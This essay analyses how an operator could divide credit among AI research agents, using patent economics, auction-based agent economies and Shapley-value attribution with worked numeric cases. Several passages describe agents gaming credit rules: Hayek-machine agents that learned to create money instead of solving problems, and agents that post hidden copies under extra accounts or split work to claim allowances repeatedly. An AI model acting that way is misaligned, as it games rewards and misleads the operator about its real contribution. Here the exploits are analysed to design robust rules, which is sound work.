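When two patents block each other, the owners have to negotiate. Merges and Nelson give the example of an original invention worth $100. If an improvement adds another $100 and the owners split that gain equally, the improver keeps $50. If it adds $900, the improver keeps only $450, although the improvement accounts for nearly all the value. They call this a hold-up problem and see the reverse doctrine of equivalents as one way to prevent it. If the owners fail to agree, which may happen, nobody can use the improvement until the original patent expires.

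In Case 1, an equal split leaves C with a loss, because C spends 12 units on an idea that adds 20 and receives only 10. These profits and losses show that the outcome depends on when A and C negotiate. They hold if either agent can veto the improved result, the two equally share any gain from an agreement, and nobody counts B's one point.

| When A and C agree on terms | A, Case 1 | C, Case 1 | A, Case 2 | C, Case 2 |
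|---|---|---|---|---|
| After both have done their work | +20 | −2 | +5 | +8 |
| After A's work, before C's | +14 | +4 | −1 | +14 |
| Before either starts | +14 | +4 | +6.5 | +6.5 |

An agent that has already spent its money bargains from a weaker position because it can no longer threaten to walk away and keep the money. Farrell (2009) states the general point in *Intellectual Property as a Bargaining Environment*: "A contract cannot guide past behavior". Even a smooth negotiation after the investment distorts the decision to invest if the investor expects it. In Case 1, C would foresee its loss of 2 and not start.

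Negotiating earlier is difficult too. C would have to explain its idea to A, who could then use it without giving C anything in return. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem for inventions in general, and Barnett argues that patents help solve it by letting inventors reveal an idea without losing control of it. In Case 2, A would have to find C before either knew the lemma was true.

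Merges returned to the problem in *Intellectual Property Rights and Bargaining Breakdown* (1994), arguing that owners of blocking patents may fail to agree because they value their contributions differently and each holds out for more. The reverse doctrine of equivalents can help even if courts seldom apply it, because an original owner who might get nothing in court has an incentive to offer reasonable terms.

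*The Economics of Improvement in Intellectual Property Law* (Lemley, 1997) compares how courts treated improvers in 50 patent cases and 80 copyright cases from 1853 to 1996. Patent law treats improvers at roughly three levels. A minor improver infringes and gets nothing, a significant one gets a blocking patent, and a radical one may owe nothing. Copyright law is harsher. Someone who improves a protected work without permission is often liable, however good the improvement, and may not own even the new parts. Lemley thought copyright should move towards the patent approach. Improvers can sometimes design around an earlier right, but otherwise they are, in Lemley's words, "at the mercy" of its owner.

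Lemley's three levels suit a research record well, with B at the lowest level and C in the middle. Under a copyright-style rule, C would lose credit for its own idea because it had built on A's, and this would discourage the work the operator wants.

### Setting the payment by rule

A fixed rule can replace the negotiation. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, lets governments grant a compulsory licence when someone cannot use a later patent without infringing an earlier one. Article 31(l) requires the later invention to be "an important technical advance of considerable economic significance". The earlier patent's owner receives adequate payment and can use the improvement on reasonable terms. The United States has generally rejected compulsory licences, although Merges and Nelson think such licences would probably be the most efficient solution to hold-up.

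The equivalent on a research record is to let C use A's method without asking and to set the upstream share of credit in advance. C then knows before it starts whether the work will earn enough credit to be worth doing. The TRIPS threshold is less useful here, because the operator has no reason to stop agents from making smaller refinements.

Some industries have made similar arrangements themselves. Barnett describes a 1915 agreement that let 79 founding members of a car makers' association use one another's patents for free. Only exceptional patents earned a royalty, which the association set by appraisal. In aircraft manufacturing, the Wright company had asked for 5% of sales, with a minimum of $10,000. The wartime pool replaced this with $200 per aircraft and capped the total for Wright and its rival Curtiss at $2 million each. An operator could likewise leave ordinary refinements free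 to build on and spend its effort appraising the few entries that many others use.

The law on damages offers a way to calculate what the improver owes. In *Garretson v. Clark* (1884), the owner of a patent on an improved mop head sued a competitor for compensation. The Supreme Court required evidence separating the value of the improvement from the value of the rest of the mop, unless the improvement accounted for the mop's entire value. Lawyers call this separation apportionment. The owner had no such evidence and received only nominal damages.

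In Case 1 the scores provide the evidence. The leading entry was worth 61 before C's idea and 81 after it, so C can claim 20, not the full 81 that a winner-takes-all leaderboard would award. Apportionment doesn't work in Case 2. The lemma and C's step are both necessary, so each agent could claim all 40 units.

Patent law is also strict with independent inventors, who generally infringe even if they have never seen the patent, apart from narrow exceptions such as one for earlier commercial use. This can produce long disputes when several people are close to an answer. Four inventors claimed a key use of the triode, and two of them, Edwin Armstrong and Irving Langmuir, filed their applications on the same day in October 1913. The Supreme Court ruled in 1934 for De Forest, another of the four, and many historians still think it decided wrongly.

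For an operator, the more useful lesson is that simultaneous discoveries are evidence of obviousness, and American courts sometimes treat them that way. If four agents reach the same refinement within an hour without reading one another's entries, their work already serves as the test with fresh agents, and the operator doesn't need to run it separately.

### When everyone may use the result

A patent owner can refuse permission, but the designer of a research system can let every agent use every entry and decide only who gets paid. Nobody can then hold up an improvement or leave it unused, so an agent's claim to payment would do less damage than a patent, and much of the evidence about the harm from patents doesn't apply. General Electric, for example, shut down competitors with injunctions after the courts upheld Edison's light bulb patent in 1891. Merges and Nelson report that the number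 of new firms fell from 26 in 1892 to 8 in 1894, and that in England improvements to the filament almost stopped while Edison's patent monopoly lasted.

Free use also weakens the best argument for broad patents. The legal scholar Edmund Kitch argued that a single owner could coordinate the development of a new technology and avoid duplicated effort. Merges and Nelson accept that competing inventors waste effort, but they doubt that any owner can foresee which improvements will work. They found no case in which the holder of a broad patent used tailored licences to coordinate other people's research. In a system of agents, a shared record can reduce duplication without giving A control over what C tries.

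Payment can still discourage refinement. Cooter and Hacohen (2020), in *Progress in the Useful Arts*, argue that patents should be strong against people who use an innovation to produce or consume, and weak against people who use it to innovate. Payments from producers and consumers bring money into research, while payments from innovators only move money between researchers and lose some of its value on the way. Nearly all use of a research record is by innovators, since agents read one another's entries to do more research. Their argument therefore supports a low upstream share, or one that the operator pays from its own funds.

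Patent law is a poor guide to the lemma in Case 2, because nobody can patent a mathematical formula. Basic science can also go without patent credit. Georges Köhler and César Milstein discovered how to make monoclonal antibodies, which bind to one specific target, and did not patent the technique. The company Hybritech used it in diagnostic test kits and patented the whole family of kits. A trial court thought that Köhler and Milstein had made the major advance and that the kits were an obvious next step, but the appeals court upheld the patent, which left Hybritech in the same position as C with all 40 units.

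Köhler and Milstein had no patent on their method, but they won a Nobel Prize for it. An agent that proves a lemma can be rewarded only through the credit rule, so the operator has to make the rule cover results that no inventor could patent. The operator also has to set the share of credit that goes to earlier work, because agents can't negotiate a share if they can't refuse others permission to use their results.

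## How large a share of later improvements the first author should get

When agents can't stop others from using their results, the upstream share ties the reward for an original contribution to the work that others build on it. Economists study how to set such a share in research on sequential innovation, where each invention builds on earlier ones, as IPdigIT's *A primer on cumulative innovations* (2014) explains.

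Suzanne Scotchmer argued in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (1991) that an early invention may be worth little by itself but make valuable improvements possible, so its inventor needs some of that later value as a reason to start. But the improver also has costs to recover, and any share given to the first inventor reduces the improver's reward. In *The Economics of Patents*, Gallini (2002) cites this work for the conclusion that stronger patents can discourage valuable follow-on research.

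### What a bargain would give each agent

*On the Division of Profit in Sequential Innovation* (Green and Scotchmer, 1995) examines how much of the later profit can go to the first innovator. In a simple version of its model, the original result is worth *x*, and the refinement adds *y* and costs *c* to make. The refiner needs the first innovator's agreement, and the two split the gains from agreeing equally.

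If they bargain after the refiner has spent *c*, they split all of *y*. The refiner ends up with *y*/2 − *c*, which is a loss unless *y* is at least twice *c*. If they bargain beforehand, they split only the surplus, *y* − *c*. In Case 1, where *y* is 20 and *c* is 12, C loses 2 by bargaining late and gains 4 by bargaining early. The timing of bargaining matters in the same way for blocking patents.

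In Case 2, where *x* is 0 and *y* is 40, an equal split after C finishes the work covers both agents' costs. Bargaining before C starts leaves A with a loss only if C can credibly refuse to work without a deal. Otherwise A can wait for C to do the work and then claim 20 units.

In this version of the model, the first author never receives more than half of what the refinement adds. Suppose the lemma had cost 21. The whole project would then cost 33 and be worth 40, so one agent doing both steps would make 7. With two agents, A would expect to receive 20, less than the lemma's cost, and would not begin. Green and Scotchmer conclude that patents should last longer when different firms make the successive inventions than when one firm makes them all. An operator of AI agents could instead add money of its own or assign both steps to one agent.

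### The range for a fixed share

Suppose the operator sets a fixed upstream share *s* in advance. In Case 1, A gets the whole share, and B gets none of it for changing a constant. C keeps (1 − *s*)*y* and A receives *x* + *sy*. C covers its cost *c* if *s* is at most 1 − *c*/*y*. If the original result cost *k*, A covers its cost if *s* is at least (*k* − *x*)/*y*.

In Case 1, C needs *s* to be at most 1 − 12/20, or 0.40. A needs nothing from C, because A's 60 units already exceed its cost of 50. In Case 2, A needs *s* to be at least 15/40, or 0.375, while C could accept an *s* as high as 0.70. A single share therefore works for both cases only if it lies between 0.375 and 0.40.

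| Upstream share | A's profit, Case 1 | C's profit, Case 1 | A's profit, Case 2 | C's profit, Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | −15 | 28 |
| 0.20 | 14 | 4 | −7 | 20 |
| 0.375 | 17.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13 |
| 0.40 | 18 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| 0.50 | 20 | −2 | 5 | 8 |

If the lemma had cost 17, A would need a share of 0.425, and no single share would work for both cases. A real record contains hundreds of such pairs. The refinement with the smallest margin sets the upper limit on the share, and the original result that earns least by itself sets the lower limit, so the operator should expect to lose some good work of both kinds.

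Even a share between 0.375 and 0.40 leaves hardly any room for risk. At 0.375, C keeps 12.5 units if its idea works, so it has to be at least 96% sure of success before spending 12. At 0.40, A is owed 16 units for the lemma, so it breaks even only if the operator detects at least 94% of uses. If two equally able agents are competing, A needs 15.4 units, a share of 0.385, before publishing the lemma is better than withholding it.

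Competition between refiners lowers the upper limit further. Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, model two firms that could each make the same follow-on invention. Only one can win the reward, and an even chance of winning does not justify the investment, so each firm invests only some of the time. With C's figures and no upstream share, each of two agents would attempt the refinement with a probability of 80%, and the chance that at least one does is 96%. With an upstream share of 0.375, these probabilities fall to 8% and 15% respectively. An operator could avoid much of this by letting an agent reserve an idea for a few hours.

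### Charging profit instead of revenue

The range is so narrow because *s* applies to everything the refinement earns, including what C needs to cover its costs. A share of C's profit would avoid this problem, because no share below 100% can turn a profit into a loss. Before any payment to A, C's profit is 8 in Case 1 and 28 in Case 2. A needs 54% of C's profit for a lemma that cost 15, and 61% for one that cost 17. So a single rate of 61% or more works for both cases, even with the more expensive lemma.

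The operator would have to know C's costs, which it can partly read from the sandbox's compute record. But at a rate of 61%, C bears only 0.39 of each unit it wastes, so it has less reason to economise, and it could book other work under the same project. The operator would also have to decide how many of C's failed attempts count as costs.

A formula with a fixed part needs no information about costs. Chen and Sappington (2018), in *An optimal rule for patent damages under sequential innovation*, study damages that combine the patent owner's lost profit with the infringer's gain, plus a lump sum that one innovator pays the other. They find that such rules can sometimes produce the best levels of both original and follow-on innovation. On a research record, the operator could take 60% of C's increment, subtract an allowance of 5 units, and charge C the rest. C would then pay 7 in Case 1 and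 keep a profit of 1. In Case 2 it would pay 19, enough for a lemma that cost 17, and keep a profit of 9. But agents would learn to split their work to claim the allowance several times. If C posted its 20 points from Case 1 in two steps of 10, it would pay a total of 2 units instead of 7.

### Protecting the leader, or leaving refinements free

O'Donoghue, Scotchmer and Thisse (1998), in *Patent Breadth, Patent Life, and the Pace of Technological Progress*, compared two kinds of patent that protect against improved products as well as imitations. One is long but narrow. It covers any improvement smaller than a set size and effectively ends when someone makes a larger one. The other covers every improvement but soon expires. They found that short, broad patents spread new products better, while long, narrow ones involve lower research costs.

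A narrow patent works well in Case 1. If A's entry is protected against improvements of less than 5 points, A gets B's point and C keeps its own, so A earns 61 and C earns 20. Unlike a minimum step, this rule credits the first author for tweaks to its method. In Case 2 A gets nothing, because C's 40 points exceed any sensible limit. The short, broad patent could cover the lemma if C used it soon enough, but then C would have a reason to wait until the protection expired.

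In *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, Bessen and Maskin (2009) argue for less patent protection. In their model, each invention builds on earlier ones and each innovator takes a different line of research, so more innovators make the next advance more likely. An inventor who is imitated loses some profit today but may later build on what the imitators discover. Inventors can therefore be better off without patents. Bessen and Maskin report that the model seems to explain what happened in the software industry.

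Suppose A and C take turns refining a method, and each refinement adds 20 points and costs 13. With a share of 0.40, whoever makes the next refinement keeps 12 points and loses 1 after costs, so the work stops. With no share, each agent makes a profit of 7 per turn. When two agents build on each other's work equally often, their royalties cancel out but still discourage each refinement. This is a good argument for a low share among agents that stay active for a long time, but a low share doesn't help an agent that proves one lemma and never builds on anyone else's work.

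### Letting the first author name a price

*Rewarding Sequential Innovators* (Llobet, Hopenhayn and Mitchell, working paper 2000, journal article 2006) replaces the fixed share with a buyout. It assumes that only the innovator knows how good its idea is and how much effort it puts into developing it. At the start, the innovator commits to a maximum price at which it will sell its rights to a future inventor, and pays a fee that rises with that price. The next inventor must pay the price and then buy a contract of its own. A high price lets the innovator keep its rights for longer, which is worth the larger fee only if the idea is valuable.

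The operator could pay the final value to whoever holds the leading entry at the end, and settle the buyouts out of that payment. In Case 1, A might set a price of 60. B pays 60 for an entry now worth 61, sets a price of 61, and sells to C, which collects 81. A earns 60, B earns 1 and C earns 20, the same as under payment by increment. A fee slightly above 1 unit would make B's purchase unprofitable, while A and C could both afford it.

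Buyouts are more useful in Case 2, because the price can suit each result. If the lemma cost 17, A can ask for anything between 17 and 28 and both agents make a profit before fees. No single fixed share could achieve this in both cases. But A doesn't know C's costs, and if A asks for 30, C won't buy and nobody uses the lemma. The fee has to be high enough to discourage such prices without penalizing agents that prove good lemmas, so the operator needs to know roughly what results are usually worth. A proof that uses ten lemmas raises another problem, because each author sets its price without considering the other nine.

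Buyouts also have to work when the same owners compete repeatedly. Hopenhayn and Mitchell (2011), in *Rewarding Duopoly Innovators*, study two firms that build on each other's inventions and are rewarded with rights to sell products. Rights promised to one firm make the other's rights less valuable. Even the best scheme in their model eventually promises one firm nearly everything. Cash rewards don't conflict this way, so an operator that can pay cash has a reason to avoid granting exclusive rights.

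### The Hayek machine

Baum (1996), in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, describes the Hayek machine, a system named after the economist Friedrich Hayek in which software agents set these prices by auction. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version, in which each agent is a small program with some money. The agents bid for the right to act on a problem. The highest bidder pays the previous winner, makes its move, and collects the next winner's bid plus any reward its move earns. An agent whose move earns no reward can therefore still profit if it leaves the problem in a state that others will pay for, much as A's lemma does.

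In such an auction, the upstream author's share depends on how many agents could take the next step. If several agents could turn the lemma into 40 points at a cost of 12, they would bid up to 28 for it, and A would receive almost all of the surplus. If only C could do it, C would need to bid only slightly more than the next-highest bidder. For a change like B's, which any agent could make, competition would give A nearly all of the gain. The auction separates obvious refinements from rare ones without the operator having to test for the difference, provided the bidders know what they can do with an entry.

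The machine's test problem was to rearrange coloured blocks, one at a time, until one stack matched a target. After training, it solved almost all random problems with targets 200 blocks high, while competing learning methods could handle at most eight blocks. It also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube. For the 200-block result, the agents had a hand-written function that counted the correctly placed blocks. Somers (2010), in *Compuchemical Economies*, notes that without this function the agents could only solve problems about a quarter of that size.

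Baum and Durdanovic attribute the results to strict rules about property and money. One agent owns the whole problem at any time, every sale is voluntary, and whatever one agent receives another agent pays. When they drew the winner at random, in proportion to the bids, the system never solved problems of more than six blocks. When too much money leaked out, the economy collapsed into essentially random agents. When agents could create money, they learned to do that instead of solving the problem. Agora's evidence score also creates credit at nobody's expense, because it rises with each citation, which is harmless if the score only measures reputation but risky if it is used as money.

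A successful agent could also create a modified copy of itself, give it starting money, and take a share of its profit. The share was usually 10%, and varying it from 0 to 25% made little difference to performance. This is the closest thing to an experiment on the upstream share, but the parent agents had not spent 15 units on proving a lemma, so it shows little about how much a first author needs.

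Others found the machine difficult to reproduce. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber rebuilt a later version in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, but it usually got stuck at stacks of five blocks. When they supplied five rules known to solve the problem, it reached stacks of 30, but progress slowed once agents could create new agents. They suspected that the new agents, which always won their auctions, kept disrupting the working solution.

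*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) revived the idea with language-model agents that differ only in their prompts. Each agent has a fixed bid, and a new agent's bid is set just above its competitors' so that the system tries it at least once. The system replaces agents that run out of money and copies rich ones with changes. On the MATH test, a team of small Llama models rose from 15.9% to an average of 43.9%, below the 51.9% scored by a single unrestricted agent. The team's best run reached 57.0%.

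The *Economy of Minds* project page reports that the full system averaged 52.5% on a test of financial research, compared with 48.0% without the auction for the right to act and 26.0% when the researchers turned off the replacement of failed agents. Replacing failed agents evidently mattered much more on this test than the auction did.

The auction also suits a research record poorly, because only the current owner can act. Hundreds of agents can build on the same lemma at once, and selling it to one would exclude the rest. An operator could still use the pricing without the sale, for instance by asking agents what they would pay to use an entry that stays open to all, but those agents would have a strong incentive to answer "nothing".

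### Whether upstream rights slow later work

Three studies of patents and similar rights measured how much they slow follow-on research, and their answers differ widely.

The working paper *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010, revised 2013) studies the race to sequence the human genome. The company Celera published a draft in 2001, but charged substantial fees for its data and required firms to negotiate a licence for any commercial discovery. These terms covered 1,682 of the 27,882 genes in the study, and ended for each gene when the public Human Genome Project sequenced it too, by 2003 at the latest.

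By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Diagnostic tests used 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others. Celera's genes might simply have been less promising, so Williams also compared the same genes before and after the restrictions ended, and Celera genes that had been restricted for longer and shorter periods. Those comparisons gave similar results, and she concludes that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%. Celera's entry may have sped up the sequencing, so the study doesn't show that the world would have been better off without the company. Williams suggests that a lump-sum reward might have worked better than the restrictions.

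Galasso and Schankerman studied the effect of US appeals court decisions that invalidate patents. A computer assigns three judges to each case at random, and individual judges vote to invalidate from 24% to 76% of the time, so whether a patent survives depends partly on luck. This let them separate the effect of the patent from the quality of the invention. Across 1,357 decisions, invalidation increased later patents' citations to the invention by about 50% over the next five years. The increase began only after two years, which suggests that it came from new research and not just publicity from the trial.

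Invalidating a patent had an effect in computers and communications, electronics, and medical instruments, but none in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology. The entire effect came from small firms that began to build on large firms' patents. Galasso and Schankerman infer that licensing usually works and fails mainly between a large owner and a small improver.

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, returned to the human genome to study actual gene patents. They compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones, and also used differences in how lenient patent examiners are. Neither method showed a meaningful effect of patents on later research.

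The studies probably disagree in large part because they looked at different kinds of rights. Celera restricted access to its data by contract, while a patent application makes the invention public. The court cases involved unusually valuable patents, and most gene patents never reach a court. Together, the studies suggest that closed data and failed negotiations do more harm than ownership itself.

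A research record with a fixed share involves no closed data or negotiations, so it should avoid most of the harm measured by Williams and by Galasso and Schankerman. But none of the studies varied the size of a compulsory payment while leaving everyone free to use the earlier work, so an operator can't learn from them whether a share of 0.375 would discourage refinements. For refinements with margins like C's, the concern rests more on the arithmetic than on the evidence.

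### Paying earlier work once its value is known

The operator could also wait and pay for earlier results once their value is clear. Tomašev and colleagues propose this for research whose importance may take years to emerge, reasoning that people agree more easily on what was valuable than on what will be. The system would use agents' logs to build a graph of which results used which, then pay royalties back along it. The researchers suggest that PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, could help measure how central each result is. It would rank a result higher if more results used it, especially results that rank highly themselves.

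PageRank alone would be a bad credit rule. The table shows the result if the operator divides the final value in proportion to PageRank, with the usual damping factor of 0.85.

| Links on the record | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, C links to B and B links to A | 38.4 | 27.6 | 14.9 |
| Case 1, B and C both link to A | 46.5 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Case 2, C links to A | 26.0 | – | 14.0 |

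In Case 2 this works surprisingly well, and both agents make a profit. In Case 1, A makes a loss whichever way the links run, and B earns at least as much as C for changing a constant. PageRank accounts for which entries link to which, but not for how much each entry added.

The operator could instead credit each entry with its increment, then have it pass 40% of whatever it receives to its parent. C would pass 8 of its 20 units to B, which would keep 4.8 and pass 3.2 to A. In a longer chain, an author ten steps back would receive about 0.01% of the latest reward. Any such rule also depends on a complete graph, but Agora's recorded links left out its four most valuable early steps.

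The main weakness, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody has an objective way to measure a scientific idea's impact over time. Citation counts are a poor substitute, and the researchers warn that the lack of clear criteria may hinder any retroactive scheme. This matters less within a single project. In Case 2 the evaluator gives C's solution 40 points, so the operator has a score for the result the lemma helped produce, though it must still decide how to divide the points. The problem is much greater when a lemma turns out to be most useful in a different field, where no common score exists.

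Late payment also leaves agents short of money. Tomašev and colleagues would let an author sell impact certificates, which are shares in its future reward, so that investors carry the risk. Suppose investors think there is a 60% chance that anyone will use the lemma. With an upstream share of 0.40, A's reward would be 16 units if someone does. The certificates are then worth at most 9.6 units when A posts the lemma, so A still can't recover its cost of 15. To cover that cost, the reward would have to be 25 units, or 62.5% of C's result, which C could afford in Case 2 but not in Case 1.

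An outside funder could pay A without taking anything from C, so A's share would have no upper limit. But paying C its full 40 and A another 25 means spending 65 units on a result worth 40, so the funder must also value the lemma for its other uses. Tomašev and colleagues see retroactive payment as an addition to grants, not a replacement. They also think agents might flood the record with early ideas to claim credit for later successes, and say only that the design would need care to prevent this.

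Another of their proposals would hold back part of a reward until an independent laboratory reproduces the result, and pay the laboratory for doing so. A proof checker can check a formal lemma in minutes. For A's method in Case 1, the operator can rerun the posted program, which takes far less than the 50 units needed to find the method. Either delay would be short, and C could start building on the result in the meantime.

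## Shapley-style attribution and what copies do to it

In Case 2, A's lemma and C's step are worth 40 units together and nothing separately, so the score provides no reason to credit one agent more than the other. The Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, divides such joint value by giving each agent its average contribution over all the orders in which the team could have formed. To use it, the operator must estimate what every possible subset of the team would have achieved on its own. Tweaks and copies cause problems when those estimates are wrong.

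### The value of a coalition

A coalition *S* is any subset of the agents, from one agent to the whole team. Its value *v*(*S*) is the score its members would have reached without the other agents. In Case 1, A alone reaches 60. B and C have nothing to change without A's method, so they reach 0, whether alone or together. A and B reach 61, A and C reach 80, and all three reach 81.

Suppose the agents join one at a time, and each receives the value it adds by joining. Three agents can join in six orders.

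| Order of joining | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 1 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 1 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 61 | 0 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 70.5 | 0.5 | 10 |

The averages are the Shapley values. For a team of *n* agents, the formula for agent *i* is

φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

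where the sum runs over every coalition *S* that does not include *i*, and |*S*| is the number of agents in it. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the agents in *S* have joined before *i* in a random order. The second is what *i* adds to them.

Shapley showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The credits add up to the team's value, so the operator avoids the budget overrun that comes from paying every agent its full marginal contribution. Two agents that add the same amount to every coalition receive the same credit. An agent that adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing. If the team's value is the sum of two scores, each agent's credit is the sum of the credits it would receive for each score alone.

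*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses a method that makes the values quicker to calculate by hand. It breaks the team's value into amounts that require different sets of agents, then splits each amount equally among the agents it requires. In Case 1, 60 units require only A, 1 unit requires A and B, and 20 units require A and C, so A receives 60 + 0.5 + 10 = 70.5. In Case 2, all 40 units require both agents, so each receives 20.

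### Half of each improvement goes upstream

In both cases, every improvement depends on exactly one earlier result, so the Shapley value gives half the credit for the improvement to that result's author. This upstream share of 0.5 is above the range of 0.375 to 0.40 that covers everyone's costs, and in Case 1 it leaves C with 10 for work that cost 12.

Costs don't appear anywhere in the formula. C would receive 10 whether its idea had cost 2 units or 19.

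Long chains make this worse, because if every result needs all the results before it, the tenth agent keeps only a tenth of its own improvement. The best method in Agora descends from 145 contributions. If each one counted as a separate player and all were necessary, whoever made the next improvement would keep less than 1% of it. Only 15 accounts made those contributions, so an operator can soften this by treating each account as one player, but a newcomer would still keep only a sixteenth.

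### A dependency too many

C built on B's file because B was in the lead. If the operator reads dependencies from the file history, it will conclude that C's idea needs B's tweak as well as A's method, and that A and C would have reached only 60 without B. C's 20 points then require all three agents, so each receives 6.67. A ends up with 67.17, B with 7.17 and C with 6.67.

B now earns 14 times as much as before, and more than C, for changing one constant. Each further tweaker between A and C would also take a share. With two tweakers in total, C would keep 5 of its 20 points.

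The operator can correct this by applying C's change to A's version and running the program. The program scores 80, so C's idea doesn't depend on B. After this one test, B loses 6.67 units, which are divided between A and C. The test is practical when a program is made of separable parts, but harder when a later change has rewritten the code around an earlier one.

### A dependency too few

Suppose agent D posts an exact copy of A's 60-point entry, and the record doesn't show where the copy came from. The operator runs D's file without A's, finds that it scores 60, and concludes that A and D are each worth 60 alone and still worth 60 together.

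When either of two agents is enough on its own, the shortcut needs one more step. The operator counts 60 for A and 60 for D, then subtracts the 60 it counted twice, half from each, so both receive 30. If D posts two copies under two names, each of the three entries receives 20, so D collects 40. A receives 20 after spending 50 to find the method, so it loses 30.

A copy with a small change does slightly better. If B conceals that it started from A's entry, its file appears to be worth 61 on its own. B then receives 31 and A receives 30, whereas B received half a unit when it was honest about this.

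Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar noticed the same problem in markets for training data. In an example from *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), two sellers offer identical data and each receives half of the payment. If one of them also sells a copy of its data, its share rises to two thirds, although the buyer's model is no more accurate. Agarwal et al. conclude that Shapley's conditions are not enough for goods that anyone can copy freely.

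*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes Shapley values as a training signal and makes the opposite claim, that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no credit. This is true when the copier joins a coalition that already contains the original. But in half of all orders the copier joins before the original author, and if its copy works without the author, it receives the full 60 in those orders.

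A copy of the lemma in Case 2 harms A even more. If A and D both appear able to supply the lemma, C receives 26.7 and A and D receive 6.7 each, which leaves A with a net loss of 8.3 after costs. C gains because it no longer depends on a single supplier, so it has a reason to welcome copies of whatever it needs.

Many systems skip the averaging and credit each agent only with its marginal contribution to the full team, a simple form of counterfactual credit. This stops the copier from profiting, but it also leaves the original author with nothing. If A's entry is removed, D's copy still scores 60, so A's credit is zero, and D's is zero for the same reason. With the copy in place, the operator in Case 1 would pay 1 unit to B, 20 to C and nothing to A, which found the method. A rival could therefore erase A's reward with little effort by copying its entry.

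In an example from Jiang and colleagues, three agents produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Each agent's Shapley value is 14/3, and its counterfactual credit is zero. Partial overlap has a milder effect. In one of their medical cases, two agents had Shapley values of 3 and 11 but counterfactual credits of 0 and 8. Those figures would fit a case in which either agent could supply 6 of the points and only the second could supply the other 8.

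If the operator knows that D copied A's entry, both problems disappear. Without A, D would have had nothing to copy, so D alone is worth zero. Under either rule, A then receives 60 and D receives nothing. A coalition's value should therefore be what its agents could have produced together, which may be much less than the score their files get. The operator can't determine that value just by running the files. It also needs provenance records that are complete enough to reveal copies and precise enough not to treat every ancestor as necessary.

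### Admitting only some orders

Another approach is to change which orders count. In four of the six orders for Case 1, B or C joins before A, whose method they changed. In 1992, Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern proposed averaging only over orders in which every agent comes after its prerequisites. In Case 1 this leaves two orders, A, B, C and A, C, B. Both give A 60, B 1 and C 20, the same as payment by increment.

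This handles both tweaks and copies. Even if the file history wrongly shows C as depending on B, the only order left is A, B, C, and B still earns 1. A copy that must come after its original adds nothing, so it earns nothing. But in Case 2 the lemma must come before the step that uses it, so A receives 0 and C receives 40.

The lemma's zero follows from the conditions that define the rule. *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022) explains that Faigle and Kern replaced the condition that equal contributors receive equal credit with one based on "hierarchical strength", the share of permitted orders in which an agent is the last of its group to join. When a group produces value only if every member is present, its members receive credit in proportion to these strengths. A refiner always joins after the author it builds on, so it receives all the credit.

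An operator could average the two rules. With a weight of 78% on the Shapley value and 22% on the restricted one, C receives 12.2 in Case 1 and A receives 15.6 in Case 2, and all costs are covered. But this average is equivalent to a fixed upstream share of 0.39, which is simpler to calculate.

If the rule only required a copy to come after its original, and refiners could join at any point, D would earn nothing from copying the lemma, but A would receive 13.3 units instead of 20. C would receive 26.7, because placing A ahead of D also makes A more likely to join before C. Small changes in the permitted orders can shift a lot of credit, as they do in the glove game. One player has a left glove, two players each have a right glove, and a pair is worth 1. The Shapley value gives the left glove's owner two thirds. *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017) discusses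 a version in which a particular right-glove owner may not join first, and the left-glove owner's share falls to one half.

So it is better to delete exact copies before calculating credit. When provenance is missing, the operator can use timestamps to keep only the earlier of two identical entries. A keeps its full credit, and the lemma in Case 2 still earns 20. However, an agent that independently found the same result an hour later gets nothing, and a copier can avoid deletion by changing one character. If the operator used timestamps to order all the entries, only one order would remain, and the rule would again be payment by increment.

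### Discounting copies and extra accounts

Designers of data markets have tried to discount duplicates without deciding who came first. *A Marketplace for Data* proposes reducing each seller's payment according to how similar its data are to everyone else's. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (Han and colleagues, 2020) shows that the Banzhaf value also resists replication. The Banzhaf value averages an agent's contribution over all coalitions with equal weight, whereas the Shapley formula gives extra weight to very small and very large ones. The paper also constructs a "robust Shapley value" with reduced weights, which keeps three of Shapley's conditions but may pay out less than the team's value.

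The table shows how these ideas apply to A's 60-point result, assuming a similarity discount that halves an entry's payment for each identical entry on the record.

| Rule | One copy: A receives | One copy: D receives | Two copies: A receives | Two copies: D receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 30 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Shapley value with discount | 15 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Banzhaf value | 30 | 30 | 15 | 30 |
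| Counterfactual credit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Orders that place copies after originals | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

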